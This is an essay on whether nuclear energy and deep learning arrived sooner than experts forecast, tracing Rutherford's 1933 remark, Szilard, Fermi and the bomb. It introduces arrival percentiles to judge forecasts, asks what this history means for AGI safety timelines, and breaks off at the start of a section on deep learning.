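# Did nuclear energy and deep learning arrive faster than predicted, and what follows for preparing for AGI?

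## The argument and what "faster than predicted" means

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often cite two failures of technology forecasting. The first is nuclear energy, which the leading nuclear physicist of the day ridiculed in 1933 and a team in Chicago released in a working reactor in 1942. The second is deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, which has often produced results sooner than forecasters expected. These writers usually conclude that work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe should start long before AGI looks close.

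Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters define it in different ways. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, defines it in *If We Succeed* (2022) as a system that can quickly learn to perform well in any setting where humans can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as a highly autonomous system that beats humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind uses a scale with five levels. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* [When will AGI really have arrived?], compares the companies' definitions and finds no agreement among them.

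Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical circuit with adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training runs examples through the circuit and changes the numbers a little each time to improve the output. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained that for most of AI's history, engineers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically, and could usually predict whether a change to the design would help. Nobody designs the inner parts of a neural network that way, and nobody fully understands them after training.

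### The argument and where it comes from

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Experts have dismissed major technologies shortly before they arrived.
2. AGI resembles those cases closely enough that it too could come with little notice.
3. No signal that everyone accepts will come early enough to start work then.
4. Safety work takes a long time, and people must finish it before the danger arrives.

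Therefore safety work should begin now.

People who use the argument seldom lay it out so formally, and they rely on different steps. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell recounts how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in a speech on 11 September 1933, and how Leo Szilard read the newspaper report the next morning and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

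Russell did not claim that AGI is near. A few lines after the moral, he calls success in the next few years "quite unlikely". On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* episode, he put the median estimate among AI researchers at 40 to 50 years and his own somewhat later. He said about half a dozen breakthroughs were still to come, though he added that a breakthrough can happen overnight. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review, notes that he wants preparation to start even if AGI is eighty years off.

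Russell's case rests mainly on how long the work could take. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes his argument that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. In his Senate testimony in July 2023, Russell combined this point with a retold Rutherford story and concluded that it is far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

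The step about warning comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophe from advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that breakthroughs tend to look decades away until shortly before they happen, sometimes even to the people who make them, and that no future event will make it clear to everyone at once that it is time to start preparing. He and Nate Soares returned to this theme in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they insist that not knowing when AGI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away.

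An essay in UnHerd relies less on history than any of these arguments. In the early 1930s, the radiochemist Frederick Soddy and Rutherford disagreed about atomic energy, and a layperson had no way to judge who was right. The sensible response was to be unsure and a bit frightened. The essayist sees the same situation today, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning of human extinction and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same methods, calling the idea preposterous. This argument would hold even if experts were right about technology most of the time, because it requires only that they disagree and that laypeople cannot tell who is right.

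A simple calculation shows how the steps of the argument depend on one another. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives to AGI arriving by year t, and suppose that the safety work takes L years. Work that starts in year s will be too late with probability F(s + L), and a delay of w years raises that to F(s + w + L). Suppose that the work takes ten years and that a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 25% chance by 2046. Starting at once leaves a 10% chance of being too late, while waiting until 2036 leaves a 25% chance. The added risk of 15 percentage points is the chance that AGI arrives between 2036 and 2046, since both plans fail if it arrives earlier and succeed if it arrives later. A signal that reliably came ten years ahead would remove this added risk, so the argument needs its premise about warning. Work that took only six months could also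 be put off with little added risk.

To "begin" preparing could mean doing a little or a lot. Russell ends his chapter on the debate with a quotation, which Slate Star Codex repeats with approval, saying that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to work on the preliminary problems and both want to avoid panic. Almost any uncertainty about when AGI will arrive justifies that much. But in 2023 Russell asked senators for licensing of AI providers, a new regulatory agency and the removal of unsafe systems from the market. If AGI turns out to be distant, these measures will have been a far greater burden than some preliminary research, so they need better support than a couple of good anecdotes.

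### What a claim of early arrival needs

A technology arrived faster than predicted if it arrived sooner than someone forecast. Checking this requires knowing the event, the forecaster, the date of the forecast, and the stated probability. Most of the famous anecdotes lack at least one of these details.

In Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, for example, Wilbur Wright tells his brother in 1901 that powered flight is fifty years away. In the supplement to the 2025 book, Wright's prediction from the same year is a thousand years. He may well have said both, but if so he was disheartened, and nobody can score either figure as a forecast. He was badly wrong if he meant that flight before 1910 was nearly impossible, but he may only have meant that he had had a terrible summer with the gliders, which isn't a forecast.

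With AGI, it is unclear what event would count as its arrival. In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scores AI systems on a fixed set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but it needed an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On the standard setup it scored 62.7%. The organisation that runs the benchmark said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

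If someone in 2015 gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, then on Brockman's reading it arrived 24 years before that date, while on a stricter reading the forecast is still open. Russell warned in 2022 that there would be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence", because a machine's abilities differ so much from one kind of task to another. If he is right, people will keep disagreeing about the date even after the systems improve.

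Small changes in a question's wording can also change the forecast. A forecaster's median forecast is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences. Asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined median 121 years away. A random subset answered a question about every *task* instead, and their median was 44 years away, though the two questions describe nearly the same state of the world. Whether AGI arrives earlier or later than the survey predicted could therefore depend on which question is used.

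### Four senses of "early"

People who call a technology early may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

In the plainest sense, "faster than predicted" means that an event happened well before the date a forecaster thought likely. Only this sense requires a full forecast with a probability attached, and only this sense bears directly on how much to trust today's predicted dates for AGI.

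Unlike a dated forecast, an outright dismissal gives no arrival time to compare with what happened. Rutherford's "moonshine" had no date, and neither did an AI100 report that, according to a passage by Russell quoted on Slate Star Codex, called superhuman robots probably not even possible. Someone who says "never" is wrong whether the technology arrives after two years or two hundred, so a wrong dismissal doesn't show that it arrived early. Dismissals are good evidence that eminent people sometimes think something is impossible because they don't see how to do it, but poor evidence about the typical error in a forecast date.

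A discontinuity is a jump above the trend of past progress, and forecasters measure it in years. If the record on some test had risen by 2 points a year and one new system adds 30, that system has delivered fifteen years of progress at the old rate. A jump can happen on schedule, as when engineers announce a new kind of machine and deliver it on the promised day. A technology can also arrive decades early without a jump, if the whole trend was steeper than people had assumed. Wu reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people looking back may not find a turning point. That could be true even if AGI arrives much earlier than the surveys suggested. The difference affects how much warning people get, because anyone who plots a steep but steady trend can at least see it.

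Rapid spread refers to how quickly people start using a technology. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov began the study of language models in 1913, and Russell told the Senate that until recently they were a moderately useful technology that barely registered in the media. Then ChatGPT made them famous. The technology seemed to most of its users to come from nowhere, but their surprise reflects what the public was paying attention to and is little evidence of what specialists had forecast. Spread also matters less to the safety argument than it first appears, because a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm while only one laboratory has it.

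### The arrival percentile

The arrival percentile is a simple measure of how early an event came relative to a forecast. If F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by year t, and the event happened in year T, then the arrival percentile is F(T). A value of 0.5 means the event came on the forecaster's median date, and a value of 0.03 means the forecaster gave it only a 3% chance of coming so soon.

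Real examples are scarcer than the anecdotes suggest, but the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book has one. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a 2.3% probability to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the arrival percentile is about 0.023, which is very low.

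A low arrival percentile proves rather little by itself. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, one in ten of the events they put at 10% should happen. For such a forecaster, a technology has a 10% chance of arriving by the date at which F reaches 0.1, so one arrival percentile in ten will be below 0.1. More generally, if every technology on the list eventually arrives, the probability that F(T) is at most u is u for any u between 0 and 1, so the values spread evenly over that range. Good forecasters should therefore produce some very low values, and a forecaster who never did would be hedging too much.

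In an invented example, two forecasters, Adams and Baker, each write down probabilities for ten technologies in 1950, and all ten have arrived by 2011. Baker expected each one to take longer than Adams expected.

| Technology | Adams's median forecast | Year of arrival | Adams's arrival percentile | Baker's arrival percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1970 | 1952 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1960 | 1953 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
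| 3 | 1990 | 1971 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1975 | 1966 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1985 | 1979 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1965 | 1964 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1970 | 1978 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1990 | 2008 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1960 | 1971 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1980 | 2011 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Adams looks well calibrated, since the ten values are spread fairly evenly across the range and one is below 0.1, as expected. But a writer looking for an example of a foolish expert could cite only technology 1, which Adams expected around 1970 and which came in 1952. With ten independent technologies, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one value below 0.1, and a 26% chance of two or more. So two striking cases are weak evidence of bias if someone chose them because they were striking.

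The table also shows why the gap in years is a bad substitute for the percentile. Technology 3 came nineteen years before Adams's median and technology 1 came eighteen years before, but technology 3 was a much smaller surprise because Adams had been less sure when it would arrive and so had spread the probability over more decades.

Six of Baker's ten values are below 0.1, where a calibrated forecaster would have one on average. If the ten technologies were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 6,800 tries. Having so many values near 0 is what we would expect from a forecaster who systematically predicts dates that are too late. But the technologies may not be independent. Cheaper computing could make five of the ten arrive earlier, and their five low values would then be closer to one surprise than to five. This objection applies especially to AI milestones,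 since many of them depend on the same few advances.

Counting only technologies that have already arrived creates a subtler bias. Suppose that in 2000 a calibrated forecaster gave each of a hundred technologies a 30% chance of arriving by 2026. About thirty will have arrived by then, each with an arrival percentile of 0.3 or less. A historian who studies only those arrivals will find that all of them came early and none came late, even though the forecaster made no mistake. The other seventy or so are left out because they haven't arrived yet.

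The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance and then sees it happen. One in ten such events should happen, so a single one does not refute the forecast, but it does favor rivals who gave the event a higher chance. If another forecaster had said 50%, a neutral observer should shift the odds between the two by a factor of five toward that forecaster. It would take a run of such events to discredit the first forecaster, for example six out of ten, as in Baker's record. A single event would refute only a forecast of 0%. Enrico Fermi, pressed to say what he meant by calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility", answered 10 percent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page of the same supplement, treats his doubts as the error of a great physicist relying on gut feeling. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the number alone, and a 10% chance of a weapon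 that powerful was already a good reason to act.

If the values cluster near 0, the forecaster should move dates earlier. If they cluster at both ends, with some technologies surprisingly early and others surprisingly late, the forecaster has been too confident and should widen the ranges. Wide ranges alone are enough to support starting now. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1977 interview, which Russell quotes, that AGI would take "five to 500 years". That range supports preparing now because AGI could take only five years, but it gives no reason to think AGI is close.

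Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is mostly in this spirit; he suspects that the best forecasters of the past said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether the event was a day away or decades away. The supplement to the 2025 book goes further and states that experts "keep being surprised" by the speed of AI. Along with the Olympiad result, it cites Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users predicted in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. In 2022 they predicted 2037, and in 2023 they predicted 2033. Both revisions were large and brought the date closer, which suggests that the older forecasts were too late. But these are three versions of one forecast about one event, which has no arrival percentile until people agree that it has happened.

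## Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1945

Nuclear energy, unlike AGI, has undisputed arrival dates, so we can compare what physicists predicted with what happened. Readers need a little physics to follow the physicists' reasoning.

### Fission, the chain reaction and k

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. A nucleus repels an approaching proton but not a neutron, so even a slow neutron can get in. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it sometimes splits into two large fragments, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts (a unit for the energies of single particles), while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. Each fission also releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, which can split more nuclei.

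The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. A reaction that starts with N fissions has N × kⁿ fissions n generations later. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

For example, suppose 100 nuclei split in a lump of uranium and release 250 neutrons. If 110 of the neutrons escape through the surface and other nuclei absorb 45 without splitting, only 95 cause fissions. Then k is 0.95, and after 100 generations the reaction has almost stopped. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. If only 95 escape, 110 cause fissions and k is 1.1. After 100 generations, the reaction has grown from 100 fissions per generation to about 1.4 million. Physicists call the size at which k reaches 1 the critical size.

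A reactor running at steady power keeps k at 1, but a bomb needs k well above 1 because it has to release its energy before it blows itself apart. With k at 2, a single fission leads to about as many fissions within eighty generations as there are nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

Reactors and bombs are both difficult to make from natural uranium. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, a lighter isotope (a form of the same element with fewer neutrons) that slow neutrons split easily. Engineers can build a reactor by combining natural uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons. To build a bomb, they have to either separate out the uranium-235, which is hard because it is chemically almost identical to uranium-238, or use a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, another element that splits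 easily. Physicists worked out nearly all of this after December 1938.

### What Rutherford said

By 1933 scientists had been arguing about atomic energy for thirty years. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their views. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected this, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. Robert Millikan, who ran Caltech, was sure that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that humans could never do titanic damage.

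Rutherford gave his speech at the 1933 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, and one newspaper had promised the end of manual labour. Rutherford disliked such talk, and the measurements supported him. A lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts when it split, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released.

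Reports of Rutherford's speech differ in how much he ruled out. In the New York Times version, which Badash and colleagues quote, he called it moonshine to say that we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and he was right. The London Times version omits that limit and has him dismissing as moonshine any hope of getting power by transforming atoms. But *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, also quotes the sentences just before that remark, which are about the proton experiments, and the remark was reasonable as a judgement on that method.

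Shorter reports were blunter. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in Nature, reduced the remark to a warning that such expectations were "the merest moonshine", although it also predicted that the neutron would become a very powerful weapon of research. The cable that reached New Zealand, printed in the Evening Star as *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), was 56 words long and contained no qualification. It also reported Rutherford as saying that the atom can be split into at least eighty constituents, which looks like a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements.

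The most sweeping version appeared six years later in A. S. Eve's biography of Rutherford, and a note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes it. In this version, Rutherford says that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent, and adds "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said this, he made a forecast about all future time that proved wrong, but he made no forecast if the New York Times reported him correctly. Quoting only the word "moonshine" leaves it unclear which version is meant.

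According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin argued in a 2011 paper that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day unlock the energy of the nucleus, but publicly played this down because he dreaded a new war with a new weapon. Two of Rutherford's remarks give this some support. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would unlock this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also credits him with understanding the energy of the nucleus better than anyone.

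Other evidence suggests that Rutherford meant what he said. In a private letter of 1922, he told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it should have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". He could have changed his mind after the neutron was discovered ten years later. But in January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if they could be produced with little energy, which suggests he was not trying to hide the idea. Most likely, he thought that every known method was hopeless but followed research on the neutron. If Jenkin is right that Rutherford concealed his real view, the remark is not an example of bad forecasting, because it was not his actual forecast.

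### Szilard's idea and his patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had left Germany for London that spring. He later recalled reading about Rutherford's speech, walking the streets, and stopping at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that enough of an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction, though he didn't know of any such element.

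Russell and others write that Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction on the morning after Rutherford's speech. Szilard himself dated it less precisely, to around the time of the meeting and elsewhere to the autumn of 1933. According to Badash and colleagues, he first went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction that used protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and was exasperated. Szilard later told Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office, and this rejection may have turned his thoughts to neutrons. A delay of a few weeks or months would matter little to the history of physics, but it would mean that Szilard did not refute Rutherford within a day.

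He applied for a patent in March 1934 and later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, to keep it secret. His main example has two alternating steps. A carbon nucleus absorbs a dineutron, meaning two neutrons stuck together, and gives off a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and gives off another dineutron:

¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + ¹n

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ²n

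Nobody had detected a dineutron. Even if the scheme worked, each step would lead to only one more, so k could be no higher than 1 and the reaction could not grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two separate ones. This would multiply the neutrons, but each reaction would use up about 1.7 million electron volts instead of releasing energy. He went on to design a power plant with a heat exchanger and a turbine, although he had no fuel for it.

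A physicist who read this in 1934 could reasonably have set it aside. The design depended on particles that might not exist and on an element that nobody had found. It does not describe a working bomb or reactor, and it looks prophetic mainly because we now know which parts were right.

Szilard's defenders think this undersells him. Rutherford himself had suggested dineutrons in 1920. According to the atomic masses published at the time, the beryllium reaction should have released energy, but those measurements were wrong. Teller explained in an interview for Web of Stories that beryllium's last neutron is so weakly bound that Szilard thought it was not bound at all. The vagueness about particles was normal for a patent, because inventors try to cover every variation. Szilard had also written about chain reactions with ordinary neutrons, named uranium and thorium as examples of elements that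 could release energy by breaking up, and realised that the material could explode above a critical thickness.

These are good points, but Szilard's mention of uranium is weaker evidence than it seems. He named it because it is radioactive, which is not what makes it suitable for a chain reaction, and he did not expect its nucleus to split in two. He had the right general principle but was mostly wrong about how to apply it.

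Most of Szilard's colleagues had never read his patent, which makes their indifference harder to excuse than if they had read it and rejected it. He wanted someone to test all 92 elements for extra neutrons, and he thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Michael Polanyi agreed that someone should do the experiment. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though perhaps he would in Russia. Even a small chance of success can justify spending £2,000 on an experiment, though it may not justify building a power plant.

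The historian Spencer Weart writes that by 1939 Szilard was the only person who had concentrated on these problems for more than five years. Others had at least thought of the principle. When the Soviet physicist Lev Landau was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he answered that it seemed to be if you used charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in 1939 that he had been considering a self-sustaining neutron reaction since 1932–35.

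Landau's answer may be the best forecast before fission. He named the discovery that would change the prospects for nuclear energy, though he gave no date. Most of his eminent colleagues extrapolated from the reactions they already knew. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington called practical nuclear energy "a dream for idle moments", and in January 1936 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

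Szilard had nearly given up by the end of 1938. His latest candidate element, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. That month, two chemists in Berlin found the reaction he had been looking for.

### Fission, and what Fermi's 10% meant

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, in the product. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Physicists had not expected this because, as Badash and colleagues explain, in forty years of experiments they had only seen nuclei lose small pieces, such as electrons, protons or alpha particles.

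Physicists could easily have discovered fission sooner. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in an apparatus that would have detected the fission fragments, but Fermi had covered the sample with a thin sheet to block ordinary alpha particles, and the sheet stopped the fragments too. The Nuclear Museum concludes that if he had forgotten the sheet even once, the discovery would have come years earlier. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer saw fragments from thorium but didn't recognize them. A forecaster in 1933 would have had to predict accidents like these as well as the physics.

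Physicists quickly accepted the news of fission. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from the fragments, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons. Soon he was talking about bombs. On 25 January 1939 Dunning saw the pulses at Columbia and wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" At about the same time, Szilard wrote that fission might lead to energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs" (quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history page).

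A chain reaction was possible only if splitting uranium released enough neutrons, which nobody had measured. Szilard wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany, and around the beginning of February he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to raise this with Fermi, who had moved to New York. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, he said that there was a remote possibility that uranium fission would release neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

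The 10% figure comes from Szilard, who told the story on tape about twenty years later, so Fermi's exact words are uncertain. As Szilard told it, the 10% was the probability that fission releases neutrons and that people can use them to make a chain reaction. Fermi might have meant only the release of neutrons and assumed that a chain reaction would follow. Either way, he gave a chain reaction no more than a 10% chance. He wasn't estimating the chance of a bomb, and he gave no date.

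Large uranium deposits don't explode, which shows that k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below 1 in natural ore. Frisch at first reasonably concluded from the lack of explosions that fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. But the deposits don't rule out raising k by purifying the uranium, adding a moderator or changing the arrangement.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* simplifies the conversation to Rabi asking whether chain reactions are "the real deal" and Fermi answering "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, Rabi had also passed on the request for secrecy, so "Nuts!" may have been partly a response to that. Yudkowsky simplifies further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before Fermi ran one himself.

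Restating Fermi's 10% chance that something can be done as a 90% chance that it can't is arithmetically correct, but it makes him sound much more committed than he was. He held that opinion for about a month, not three years. He gave the number before anyone had done the decisive experiment, which came within weeks. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from uranium, and Fermi soon saw them with his own apparatus. In mid-March he was in Washington explaining the research to the US Navy.

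An experiment like this can change a forecast a lot. To use invented numbers, suppose Fermi's 10% combined a 20% chance that fission released several neutrons with a 50% chance of a chain reaction if it did. Once experiments detected those neutrons, his estimate should have risen to 50%. In April 1939, after a team in Paris had reported 3.5 neutrons per fission, the British physicist G. P. Thomson thought there was about an even chance of a power source and a far lower chance of a bomb.

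Fermi's number was a poor forecast, but not a disastrous one. He gave 10% to a chain reaction working at any time, and one working by December 1942 could not be more likely than that, so its arrival percentile was at most 0.1.

### From Bohr's doubts to Trinity

In February 1939 Bohr worked out that slow neutrons were splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, not the common uranium-238. This made a reactor difficult and a bomb apparently hopeless, since a bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235. Nobody had separated a useful amount of it. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, and their weights differ by little more than 1%.

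On 16 April Bohr discussed the possibility of a bomb at Princeton with Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and others, and ruled it out. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. But he did not deny the physics, and at the end of the month he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory.

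Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought the next generation would build the atomic bomb, if anyone did. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, didn't believe that it could be built. Even Szilard, who took the danger most seriously, expected a bomb to be too heavy for an aeroplane. In the letter he drafted for Albert Einstein, which Einstein sent to President Roosevelt that August, he warned that a bomb carried by boat could destroy a port.

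Governments began to act anyway, though on a small scale. By the summer the German army had an office for nuclear research. Britain asked about Belgian stocks of uranium, but British uranium research nearly ended when war broke out. The American military provided $6,000 early in 1940.

In the spring of 1940, a calculation by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, revived the idea of a bomb. As recently as June 1939, Peierls had thought it improbable that anyone would separate a tangible amount of uranium-235. He and Frisch now found that a few kilograms would be enough for a bomb, where earlier estimates had run to tons. Nearly pure uranium-235 contains little uranium-238 to absorb neutrons, so fast neutrons can sustain the reaction without a moderator. Their memorandum also suggested how to bring the pieces together without setting the bomb off too early.

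The estimate of a few kilograms was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But the conclusion still held, because a determined country could produce 64 kilograms, while it might not have been able to produce tons. The MAUD Committee, the British group that took up their work, reported in July 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

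Fermi and Szilard were meanwhile trying to get a chain reaction in natural uranium. They began with ordinary water as the moderator, and for a time in 1939 they believed it would work. Then the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb too many. That July, Szilard calculated that graphite looked much better. Fermi was spending the summer away studying cosmic rays, which suggests he did not expect a breakthrough in the next few months. After building dozens of experimental assemblies, first in New York and then in Chicago, his team started, controlled and stopped a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

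That success also opened another way to make a bomb. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton had suggested that the neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that slow neutrons could split. Neither Fermi nor Szilard had thought of this. The element was plutonium. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

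The MAUD committee had allowed two and a half years for work that took four, so its date was about a year and a half too early. Forecasts improved as the factories started to deliver material. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945, and it was ready within days of that date.

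### When would the Soviet Union have one?

After 1945, estimates of when a second country would build a bomb differed by more than a decade. This should have been easier to forecast than the first bomb, because everyone now knew that a bomb was possible and the Americans knew in detail how to make one.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach America's current position in three or four years. The United States was then ten months from a test, so their estimate implied that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in 1948 or 1949 if it started at once. Groves thought the Russians might need as long as twenty years. He believed they had little uranium ore, and he had a low opinion of their industry.

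In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its estimate on 20 September because it had not yet learned of the test.

The Soviet test came before the date the CIA had called the earliest possible, so its arrival percentile was close to zero. This was a much worse forecast than Fermi's 10%, even though the agency had far more information. Its analysts understood how to build a bomb but knew very little about the progress of the Soviet programme. Spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, had given the Russians the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet geologists had found more uranium than Groves had allowed for. Bush and Conant's rough rule about capable countries was more accurate than the CIA's reports five years later.

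### Did the forecasts become good?

Before December 1938, physicists had no basis for calculating when nuclear energy would arrive. The date depended on whether some nucleus would split when a neutron hit it and how many neutrons would come out, and both facts could have been different. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who later worked on the bomb, recalled that many of his colleagues had hoped there would be too few neutrons for a chain reaction. If they had been right, every version of Rutherford's remark would now be considered sensible, although he would have had the same evidence.

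The sceptics had no way of knowing that a reactor was nine years off, so we can't fairly blame them for missing that. But Eddington and Bohr were wrong to conclude that usable nuclear energy was remote just because no known reaction would produce it. Vernadsky's range, from soon to a hundred years, was about as precise as the evidence allowed. It contained the right answer and was wide enough to justify some thought about the consequences.

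Physicists' forecasts became much better once they knew about fission, though not immediately. Their doubts in 1939 were too strong, in some cases because they had not done the necessary calculations. Bohr had identified uranium-235 as the important isotope a year before Frisch and Peierls asked how little of it a bomb would need. Still, very few of the people closest to the work ruled out a bomb. They disagreed about the odds, changed their minds when new measurements came in, and mostly kept working. By 1941 a committee was able to predict a date for the bomb, though the date was too early.

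The case therefore only partly supports the claim that experts dismiss technologies shortly before they arrive. The famous dismissals come from 1933 to 1936, when nobody knew a way to release nuclear energy on a useful scale. From 1939 onwards physicists could describe one, and most of the doubts were about its size and cost. Anyone applying this history to AGI has to judge whether researchers can already describe a way to build it, and people who disagree about AGI usually disagree about that too.

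The date of the first bomb also depended on how much effort went into building it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Badash and colleagues suggest that history might have been different if anyone had been able to predict that cost. Bohr was nearly right about how much effort a bomb would take, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make that effort. The decision to make it depended less on nuclear physics than on the fear that Hitler would get a bomb first.

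## Deep learning and the forecasts made about it

Forecasts about deep learning are easier to check than forecasts about the bomb. Since 2021, several organisations have asked people for numerical forecasts of specific results by specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. For earlier years, we have mostly dismissals and passing remarks, much as we do for nuclear energy.

### History: from ImageNet to the MATH contest

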